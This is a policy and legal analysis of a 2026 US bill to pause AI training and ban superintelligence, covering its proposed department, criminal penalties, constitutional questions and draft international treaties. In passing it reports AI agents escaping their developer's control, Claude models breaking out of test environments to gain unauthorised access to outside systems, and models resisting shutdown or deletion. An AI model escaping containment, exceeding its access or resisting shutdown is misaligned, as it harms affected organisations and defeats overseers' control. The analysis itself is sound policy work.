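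A permanent ban is harder to justify, because the sponsors' main argument is that companies are building something they cannot control, and the ban would remain even if researchers solved that problem. Some supporters have another reason for never building superintelligence, such as a belief that humanity does not need it or that nobody should hold so much power. Others seem to want something less final. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Hardin reports that in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans supported a conditional ban, under which superintelligence would wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

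Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter, opposes the bill largely on these grounds. He could accept a pause of several years, until researchers know more about regulation and about making AI do what people intend. But he thinks a permanent American ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who would let developers build more capable, general and autonomous systems "only if and when" they can show an independent authority that they have sufficient control. Work on narrow tools, and on systems much weaker than today's strongest, could continue without that proof.

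Marcus argues that such a rule gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, since success would earn them permission to build. Under a permanent ban, the same research could never earn a company the right to build superintelligence, although it might still help the company get approval for lesser systems. Aguirre's wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the prohibition stays in place while safety is uncertain. But a developer may be unable to prove that a system is safe before building it, a weakness Dean Ball also saw in the 2025 statement. If the authority insisted on proof, the conditional ban could last as long as the permanent one, and if it accepted weaker evidence, companies would press it to lower the standard further.

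Casar has since described a conditional ban. Reason reports that, in a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. He wanted it to apply "until we have better control on the situation". This condition is closer to the 2025 statement than to his own bill, and someone would have to judge when the control was good enough.

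## Who would decide which AI systems may be built?

After the pause, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which advanced AI systems companies could release. It is less clear who would decide which ones they could train. The bill would require companies to send the department a plan before they develop a system, but neither Stan nor Roll Call reports that the department has to approve the plan before training begins.

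### The department and its advisory board

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, confirms that the department in the bill text would have Cabinet rank, like the Treasury. Its head would presumably be a secretary whom the president nominates, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss at any time. Congress itself would ban superintelligence and leave most of the rules for lesser systems to the department. Sanders and Casar gave the agency the job of writing the safety rules in their September 3 summary, although the trade publication MeriTalk reported that month that Congress would write them.

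In the same summary, Sanders and Casar proposed an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts to give the agency "independent scientific and technical advice". The bill text keeps a similar board, but the board would have no veto, so an AI secretary could overrule it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this to its outside experts over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020, ten of the 11 experts rejected the main evidence for the drug and the other was uncertain, but the FDA approved it seven months later.

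The sponsors did not specify in the summary who would appoint the board, whether its members could own shares in AI companies, or whether they would have to publish their advice. Publishing the advice would help a lot. In the United States, a committee of outside experts reviews applications to build nuclear reactors in public reports, so regulators who disagree with it have to do so openly.

The 2025 signatories named nobody to judge whether scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe. The 2023 pause letter called for "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI" but did not describe them. Sanders's data centre bill, the US Senate's S. 4214, left the design of federal review to later legislation. He and Casar have now proposed a design in their bill, under which nobody would judge whether superintelligence was safe, because it would be illegal either way. The secretary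 would judge whether a weaker system was safe enough to release, and presumably whether a system had become superintelligent, and could decide both against the view of most scientists. The public would have a say mainly through the senators who confirm the secretary and the comments that federal agencies usually invite on proposed rules.

### One company's path through the department

Suppose that a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the bill's threshold, once the pause is over.

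A company first needs a charter to operate, and later needs approval for a particular model. National banks similarly need a federal charter to operate and can lose it. Stan reports no criteria for granting an AI charter and no limit on how long it lasts. Companies that only sell advanced AI would also need a charter. That could include thousands of firms, since one that offers a tutoring app built on another company's model is arguably selling advanced AI. A university that trained a large model and gave it away might not need a charter.

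The company then submits its plan. Roll Call writes that the company would also need "final approval" before public deployment, and "final" suggests an earlier decision, perhaps on the plan. If the department can reject a plan, officials could stop a training run because of its size, its data or the company's weak security. If the company only has to file the plan, it could start training the next day, and officials would not assess the model until it existed. This is the most serious gap in the process, because the sponsors mainly fear losing control of a system during development. The department could close the gap through its rules, but a later secretary could change them.

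The agency would also monitor frontier AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the September 3 summary. That could mean a quarterly report from the company, tests at fixed points in the training run, or officials with a live view of the company's computers. A quarterly report would not have helped against OpenAI's escaped agents, which the company itself took nearly two weeks to notice.

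Testing can cause accidents too. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The department would therefore have to check its testers' security as carefully as the developers'.

The tests might reveal that the model tries to avoid being shut down. Sanders and Casar's summary lists this, along with unauthorised cyberattacks, as an example of a dangerous ability whose removal the agency would supervise. The company could train the model further until the behaviour stopped appearing in tests, but such training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, and more training may bring it back. Starting again with different data would be more thorough but could cost as much as the first attempt. The sponsors did not say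 which remedy the agency should accept. If the trait is also one of the precursor characteristics in the bill text, possessing the model would itself be illegal, so the company would need explicit permission to keep it while repairing it.

The company then applies to release the model. Neither Stan nor Roll Call mentions a deadline for the department's answer, a standard of proof or a right of appeal. Frequent model updates are another difficulty. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent security fixes, but if only the first version needs approval, a company could get a weak model approved and then strengthen it. The Food and Drug Administration has a sensible rule for medicines, which requires approval for major changes but lets manufacturers report minor ones afterwards.

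If officials instead find that the model is superintelligent, the agency would supervise its destruction, according to the September 3 summary. In practice, the company would delete the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from every server and backup. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a milder version of this in 2021, when it made a photo app called Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. Unlike Everalbum's software, a superintelligent model might copy itself to another computer or argue against its deletion. It is also unclear whether the company would have to destroy the code and data, which it could use to train the model again. The sponsors did not explain whether a company could contest the finding before deletion. Because deletion is irreversible, it would be sensible to shut the model down, lock away the weights and hold a quick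 hearing first.

### Earlier plans for licensing

Sam Altman proposed much of this in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from developers who broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, who now opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, testified beside him and said the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of the technology.

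Blumenthal chaired that hearing, and Hawley was the subcommittee's senior Republican. In September 2023 they published a framework for a law that would have an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Their 2025 bill kept the testing but assigned it to the Energy Department, and it dropped the licences.

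Other proposals went further. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* summarises a 2024 model law that would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with permits for AI systems, monitoring of AI hardware and emergency powers. In June 2026 Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create a new department. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors.

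No document links any of these plans to the Sanders and Casar bill. The sponsors cited none of them in their September 3 summary, and they could easily have arrived at licensing independently, since it is already used for medicines, banks and nuclear reactors. A more likely source for the charter is Sanders's 2019 presidential campaign, in which he proposed that large corporations obtain a federal charter from a new bureau in the Commerce Department. The shared term is suggestive because "charter" is much less common than "licence" in debates about AI, but this link also rests only on resemblance.

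### The three proposals of December 2026

Members of Congress who want binding rules without a ban have mostly proposed a smaller institution. The three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December would all have a Commerce Department regulator evaluate advanced AI, and none would ban superintelligence as such.

| Proposal | Regulator | How officials could stop a model | Other main features |
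|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | In the Commerce Department | Block it as dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | In the Commerce Department | Refuse approval before release | Licensing of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | In the Commerce Department | Block it as dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
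| Sanders and Casar's bill text | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refuse approval before release | Charters, a pause, and permanent bans on superintelligence and on precursor characteristics |

Schiff's proposal and the Sanders and Casar bill would both require a company to get federal approval for a model well short of superintelligence. They differ on superintelligent systems, which only Schiff's regulator could approve. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with anything like a pause. Its regulator could require companies to limit the growth of capabilities, although most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, so they might also notice problems during training, before anyone applied to release a model.

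The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since the summer. In June, Trahan supported a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would license private auditors and require every developer with revenue above $500 million to hire them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The Institute for Law & AI described this as a compromise by someone who had strongly supported more oversight.

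In July she cosponsored the original FRONTIER Act with two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. ARI and its partners had asked the Senate for this in September, along with government-set standards and independent audits, but they did not ask for a new department.

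The White House already controls some releases without any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This makes it harder to argue that federal review before release is unworkable, or to oppose a department on the grounds that it would bring politicians into these decisions. A statute could at least set out the criteria and let companies challenge a refusal in court.

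### Is a separate department a good idea?

The White House says AI needs no regulator of its own. On 1 and 2 September, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which recommend using each industry's existing rules and advise against new AI-specific regulators, according to the news site Forkast. Michael Kratsios, who helped host the meeting, said that policymakers need not treat each new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Relying on existing rules works well for AI that reads X-rays, because medical regulators already know what a bad diagnosis is, but badly for a general-purpose model that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers. Prosecutors can act after a break-in, but no industry regulator is responsible for preventing one.

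Another option is to publish advice that companies can choose to follow. Common Dreams reports that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Guidelines could be ready much sooner than a new department. But the companies already had their own safety policies when the summer's incidents happened, so more voluntary advice would probably not have prevented those incidents.

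If Congress wants a regulator with the power to refuse, the history of nuclear regulation is a good reason to keep it out of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion had weakened the safety work, so Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies. A Commerce regulator might face the same pressure whenever a strict decision threatened American sales abroad.

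A separate department would still answer to the president, who could use approvals to reward friends or extract favours. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at the network. An AI secretary could ask a company to change how its chatbot talks about politics, and a company with billions invested in an unreleased model would find it hard to refuse. Making the regulator an independent commission might not help much, since the FCC is one. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let Trump remove members of several such bodies while their lawsuits continued.

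Large companies might also gain influence over the department. They can afford lawyers to prepare charters and plans, while a start-up spending $14 million on a training run may not. Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal suspected him of wanting licences to keep out newcomers. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, which makes that explanation less convincing. But a company that opposes a regulator can still win it over later by hiring its officials or supplying most of its experts. Companies could also influence the June draft's private auditors, perhaps more easily, because the auditors would be paid by the companies they inspect. The federal centre could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence, but only if someone noticed the failure.

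Good examiners will be expensive, because a leading AI company may pay a skilled researcher several times what the government does, and most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year. The June draft would let its Commerce regulator pay technical experts above the normal scale, and it authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Paying 200 people $500,000 each would use all of that and leave nothing for computers, although the regulator could also charge fees. Sanders and Casar mention no such pay rule in their summary.

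Too few examiners would mean long delays. Suppose 12 developers each submit four models a year and a team of ten needs three months to review one. Each team can finish four reviews a year, so the department needs 12 teams, or 120 examiners, to handle all 48 models. With half that number, it would finish 24 and add 24 to the backlog every year. Officials would then be tempted to approve familiar companies quickly, which would make the start-up's position worse. A deadline would help only if the law also kept a model off the market when the department missed it, because otherwise a staff shortage could get untested models approved.

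Building the new department from nothing would add to these problems. The Department of Homeland Security was running within about three months of the law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies and their employees. The closest equivalent for AI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the June draft would have strengthened. Moving it into the new department would give the secretary some experienced testers on the first day, but far fewer people than the bill's duties require.

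## What changes when an appeal becomes a federal crime?

The AI labs ignored the 2023 pause letter and faced nothing worse than criticism. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, someone who built a banned system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could close the company they worked for. Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

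### Prison and dissolution

In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar proposed these penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban, so a project could be criminal even if it failed. The bill text may set lighter penalties for some violations, since Cappelletti writes that violators could face up to 20 years "in some cases". Twenty years is the maximum, and a judge would set the actual sentence.

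Laws on technology companies usually rely on fines. Hawley and Blumenthal's daily fine would come to at least $365 million a year. In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) notes that fines under the EU's AI Act are capped at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and argues that a company can treat such sums as a business expense. Unlike a fine on the company, a prison sentence falls on the executive personally and can't be passed on to shareholders.

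The "corporate death penalty" would permanently end a company's business, according to MeriTalk, and a court would order the dissolution, according to Ganglani's personal blog. The blog is weak evidence for such an important point, but American courts do normally have the final word on closing a company against its will, and they are reluctant to do it. In 2022 a New York judge also used the phrase "corporate death penalty" when he refused to dissolve the National Rifle Association, whose leaders the state had accused of misusing its money. He thought the state could pursue the leaders without closing the organisation.

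Federal regulators have been cautious too. They can revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. But when TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, its regulator limited the bank's growth in the United States and let it stay open. An AI secretary might be just as unwilling to close a company whose models were used to run hospitals and government offices.

A wrongful dissolution would be very hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. Almost nothing was left of the firm three years later, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without enough proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

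Dissolving a company would not get rid of its model. The researchers could join a competitor, and somebody would have to decide what to do with the chips and the weights. The separate power to destroy a superintelligence therefore matters more for safety than the corporate penalty does.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example of two labs, a penalty worth more than 2 points made stopping the better choice, assuming that violators were always caught. If the government caught only one violator in ten, the penalty would have to be worth more than 20 points. Severe penalties can make up for some shortage of inspectors, but they are unlikely to deter a company that expects never to be caught.

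### Who could be charged, and for what?

The precursor ban prohibits any "person" from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a listed system. In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies. Stan describes the ban on superintelligence itself as covering building and deploying.

An engineer who trains a banned model develops it, and an executive who orders the work very likely does too. Ganglani also expects the penalties to reach both engineers and executives. A cloud company that stores the weights might possess the model, and an investor who pays for a training run funds its development. In a federal statute, the word "person" does not normally include the federal government, so unless the drafters wrote otherwise, a military laboratory could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Yudkowsky expressly ruled out such an exception in 2023.

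Recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. It requires less than intention or knowledge, but more than carelessness, since a careless person may never have noticed the risk. An investor who sent money after reading a warning that the next model would probably be illegal might be reckless, while a shareholder who had no idea what the laboratory was doing would not be.

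Where Congress has not specified a mental state, the Supreme Court has often required knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government had to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically, because many people innocently own rifles. Congress can choose a lower standard if it does so clearly. Under the bill, prosecutors could apparently convict a developer who did not know that a model was illegal but knew of a serious risk that it was. For an attempt, however, federal courts ordinarily require proof that the person intended the crime.

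The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. A company could face charges for keeping a model after the bill became law, but not for training it beforehand. If any existing model has a listed trait, its owner would need a grace period to remove the trait or delete the model.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The statutes behind the sponsors' nuclear comparison are harsher than their 20-year term suggests, but they also require more proof of what the defendant knew.

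| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a nuclear or similar weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2122, with penalties in 2272(b) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2131, with penalties in 2272(a) | Having or using a nuclear reactor without a licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
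| The bill text | Violating the bans or the pause | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years in some cases |

The sponsors' figure matches only the first of these laws. Someone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without permission faces at least 25 years in prison, more than the bill's maximum. The bill would impose shorter sentences but cover a much wider range of mental states.

The difference in mental states matters because nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90 percent. Raising the share takes a specialised plant, and inspectors can measure the result in a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI model's abilities, by contrast, may become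 clear only after training. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) warns that lawyers can propose AI rules that are technically impossible, and a criminal limit on abilities that nobody can measure before training comes close to being such a rule.

Federal law defines an atomic weapon partly by its principal purpose, so a power station is not a weapon even though it uses atomic energy. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as reporters describe it, does not mention purpose, so a company that wanted only to cure cancer would still break the law if its model became capable enough.

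But the comparison with nuclear law supports the sponsors' main point that Congress may punish people for making something extremely dangerous before anyone uses it. Nuclear law also bans private weapons while licensing reactors, much as the bill bans superintelligence while chartering lesser systems. The pause resembles nuclear law more closely than the ban does, since a developer can count operations before and during training and would find it hard to pass 10^25 without noticing. Enforcement would still be harder than for uranium, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

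### Vagueness

No court has ruled on a ban on a type of AI model, and scholarship on AI and the Constitution is mostly about speech. Unless a scholar is named, the arguments about the bill in the rest of this section are inferences from general legal doctrine, not settled law.

A criminal law has to tell ordinary people what it forbids and keep prosecutors from choosing their targets arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent crimes. The clause covered any crime with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical burglary or car chase and guess how dangerous it was, and they still disagreed after years of trying.

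A defendant could say much the same about the bill. It apparently does not specify which humans a model must outperform, and a judge would have to predict the future of a technology to decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. Many laboratories routinely use automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different settings for a training run, and Ganglani argues that even this is a weak form of self-improvement.

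The government's best reply comes from the same case, in which the justices said that a law can usually apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. Here, examiners would test a real model instead of imagining a typical one. The Court has also held that requiring guilty knowledge can make a vague law fairer. A recklessness requirement might help in the same way, since a developer who knew that a model was probably illegal has had some warning. But that warning helps little if nobody can say what makes a model illegal.

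The pause would very likely survive this challenge because its threshold, 10^25, is a specific number. A court would probably also uphold the ban against the maker of a system that outperformed every expert at everything, since courts seldom let someone whose conduct is plainly illegal challenge a law over its borderline cases. Someone whose model beat typical adults but not professionals would have a much better defence. The outcome for precursor characteristics depends heavily on whether the six listed traits are the whole list or only examples.

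### Code and research as speech

American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech since the encryption disputes of the 1990s, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. But code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but they allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did and the government had a substantial reason for it that was unrelated to anyone's ideas.

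The government would argue that a ban on superintelligence is also aimed at what a machine does. The ban would apply whether the system wrote political essays or only ran a chemical plant. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that weights differ from the source code in the encryption cases because people use weights to run a model, not to communicate with each other. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib reached a similar conclusion about what models write, partly so that governments could regulate dangerous systems.

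Other scholars would give AI more protection. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment should generally cover what AI programs write, in part because their users have a right to receive information. On that view, banning a model also restricts the rights of people who would have read its answers. Researchers could add that weights are a form of information, and that Congress rarely makes possessing information a crime.

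The precursor ban is more exposed to this challenge than the ban on superintelligence. Two of the listed traits, deceiving humans and helping with weapons design, depend on the content of a model's output, and courts are much stricter with laws that single out speech by its content. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and had restricted no more speech than necessary. It surely has a compelling reason to prevent a biological attack, but not to prevent every kind of deception, such as a chatbot bluffing at poker.

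Publishing a paper about a new training method should remain legal, since publishing is not among the four acts that Reason lists. A case from nuclear law suggests that banning publication too would be hard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

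### Congress's delegation to the department

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress may leave details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for giving an agency too much power since the 1930s, and in 2025 it upheld a federal telephone and internet subsidy fund against the same objection by six votes to three.

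*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the closest precedent, because an agency's decision in that case created a crime. Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, and a couple convicted of making one argued that only Congress could ban them. The justices unanimously disagreed. They thought Congress had given enough guidance by requiring the attorney general to consider several listed factors and find an imminent hazard to public safety first. They left open whether Congress must give more guidance than usual when breaking an agency's rule is a crime.

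A company challenging the bill would focus on the charters. Stan reports no criteria for granting them. If the secretary can refuse a charter for any reason, and working without one is a felony, the secretary in effect decides who is a criminal. Several Supreme Court justices have said they want tighter limits on Congress's power to delegate. The Court also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic importance.

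The government would answer that Congress made the most important decisions itself, by banning superintelligence and setting the compute threshold. And because Congress would have created the department to regulate AI, no one could say the department had found its powers in an old statute about something else. These are strong answers, and the bill would probably survive, especially if its sponsors added a list of factors for granting charters.

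Even then, the secretary could not decide a criminal case. A jury would have to agree beyond a reasonable doubt that the model met the definition, and the judge interpreting that definition would not have to follow the department's reading. The department might therefore have a model destroyed as a superintelligence while a jury acquitted the people who built it.

### Compensation for destroyed models

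The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A leading model may be worth billions of dollars to its owner, so it matters whether an order to destroy one counts as a taking.

The government could rely on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that was harmless to them but ruined apples, so the state ordered owners near orchards to cut their cedars down. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may destroy one kind of property to save another that it considers more valuable to the public, and Virginia did not have to pay for the lost value of the trees. By the same reasoning, Congress can presumably order a model destroyed to protect humanity.

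The companies could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers successfully challenged a programme that made them hand over part of their crop. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of goods, as it must for land. That ruling would help a company more if officials kept its model for study than if they ordered the model deleted, because deletion would give the government nothing it could use.

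A company that built a superintelligence after the ban took effect would have a poor claim to compensation, since it would have made something it had no right to own. The owner of a model that was legal when finished and was later banned would have a more sympathetic case, though courts have often denied compensation in such cases too. In 1887 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a Kansas brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state prohibited alcohol. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by paying for older models, but the cost might lose them votes.

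### An engineer whose model turns out too capable

Suppose the pause has ended and an engineer is leading a training run at a company with a charter. Under the law, a model is a superintelligence if it does better than professionals on more than 50 of 100 tasks. The company forecasts that its new model will do better on 40, with a one in 20 chance that it will do better on more than 50. The engineer has read the forecast, and the company has sent its plan to the department.

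She does not intend to build a superintelligence, so prosecutors would have to show that she was reckless. She knows about the risk, so the question is whether a one-in-20 chance is substantial. It might not be for a minor harm, but a jury could decide otherwise when Congress has treated the harm as the possible end of humanity. Her defence is that she followed a careful forecast and that the department saw the plan and raised no objection. That would probably be enough, but a cautious lawyer might still advise her not to start.

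Two thirds of the way through, a test shows the model already does better than professionals on 49 tasks and is still improving. She tells her manager, who orders her to continue because a competitor is about to release a new product. If she obeys, both are taking a risk they know is very high, and a manager's order is not normally a defence. The chief executive, who has not seen the result, may be safe unless prosecutors can prove he deliberately avoided seeing it.

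If she had never run the test, the case against her would be much weaker. A recklessness standard can therefore discourage people from looking for danger, which is the opposite of what the sponsors want. The department could correct this by requiring tests at fixed points in every run and treating a missed test as a separate offence.

Now suppose that nobody tested the model until the end of training, and the finished model does better on 58 tasks. The engineer may have committed no crime during training, but she and the company now have a model they know is illegal, and keeping it may itself be a crime. Deleting it at once could be legally risky too, because destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, under 18 U.S.C. 1519. She would not be guilty if she deleted the model only for safety, but she might have to convince a jury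 of that.

Under federal rules on dangerous germs, a medical laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not need to have registered in advance to handle it. The laboratory must report the find, keep the sample secure, and normally destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. A similar exemption in the bill could protect the engineer from prosecution if she stopped the model, disconnected it and called the department within hours. It should not cover the manager who ordered her to continue after seeing the score of 49.

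## Can a US law achieve what was asked of the whole world?

A US law could stop most of the companies closest to superintelligence, because most of them are American. It could not stop a laboratory in China, so Sanders and Casar rely on diplomacy and export controls for that. Earlier calls were broader. The 2023 pause letter addressed all AI labs, and Yudkowsky wanted a halt in every country. The 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone in particular, but its signatories would hardly have been satisfied with a prohibition that left out a major power.

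A US law could cover more of the industry than any other country's law. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it examined was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. These shares are rough because the study covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

The law's reach over American companies' operations abroad, such as Google DeepMind's London headquarters, is less certain. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Neither Stan nor Roll Call reports a clause in the bill that extends it abroad. Without one, an American company might try to do its largest training runs in the Persian Gulf. A foreign company that offered a banned model to American customers would probably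 be deploying it in the United States, but it could obey the law by leaving the American market.

### The bill's foreign policy

According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, the bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Roll Call reports that the bill text would also require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence. As described there, this duty covers only the ban. American diplomats would not be instructed to seek a worldwide version of the pause, even though the pause is the part that would immediately burden American companies.

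Congress can do little to enforce an instruction to negotiate. The president conducts negotiations with other countries, and a president who disliked the ban could do as little as send a junior official to a single meeting. If negotiations produced a formal treaty, it would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

Export controls are easier to write into a statute, and Congress once used them to push other countries towards inspections. In 1978 it made most exports of nuclear fuel conditional on international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, and told the president to renegotiate older agreements. But the law allowed exceptions. In 1980 US nuclear regulators unanimously rejected a shipment to India, which refused those inspections, but President Carter approved it.

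The sponsors did not say in the summary which products or countries the controls should cover. Sanders's data centre bill was much more specific and would have cut off chips to every country without comparable laws, including allies. "Allied coordination" suggests a friendlier approach, which the United States needs. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stopped cooperating, American controls would be much weaker.

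### A draft treaty with numbers

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains a full draft treaty and an explanation of each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

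The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and let the technical body monitor them. They could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train one further. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations, which the draft would forbid but the bill's pause would allow.

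Those limits would be hard to enforce unless somebody knows where the chips are. The draft would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a facility that inspectors can monitor, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would apply to many university departments.

A calculation helps explain the figure of 16. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for the bill's threshold, 16 of them perform 6.4×10^15 a second. A hidden cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24. To get there sooner, a cheat would have to hide many such clusters and link them together, which would give inspectors and spies more to find.

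The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so knowing where they are is not enough to tell how they are being used. Scher and colleagues would therefore have inspectors verify both location and use. Verifying use is technically harder, because a company has good reasons to keep its code and its customers' data from a foreign inspector.

The draft also restricts research, which neither of the Future of Life Institute's appeals did explicitly. Countries would ban algorithm research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research that would make cheating easier, such as methods for training one model across scattered computers. The technical body would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

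This is probably the least attractive part of the plan. A mathematician with a laptop can improve a training method, so enforcement would mean monitoring people as well as buildings. But without it, the compute limit would become less effective as training methods improved. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a year after the draft appeared, a training run of 10^24 operations could do what had needed about 2.8×10^24 when the draft came out.

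Countries outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them or a cheating member came close to building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its hardware as a last resort. Yudkowsky made essentially the same proposal in 2023, in blunter language. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would work if governments adopted it at once, though new methods might weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

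### A Narrow Path

In October 2024, ControlAI had published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*, written by its founder, Andrea Miotti, and others. The plan aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Each country would begin at home by licensing powerful systems and banning AI that can improve other AI or break out of its environment. Governments would then build international institutions to hold everyone to the same limits, and later develop AI that people can control.

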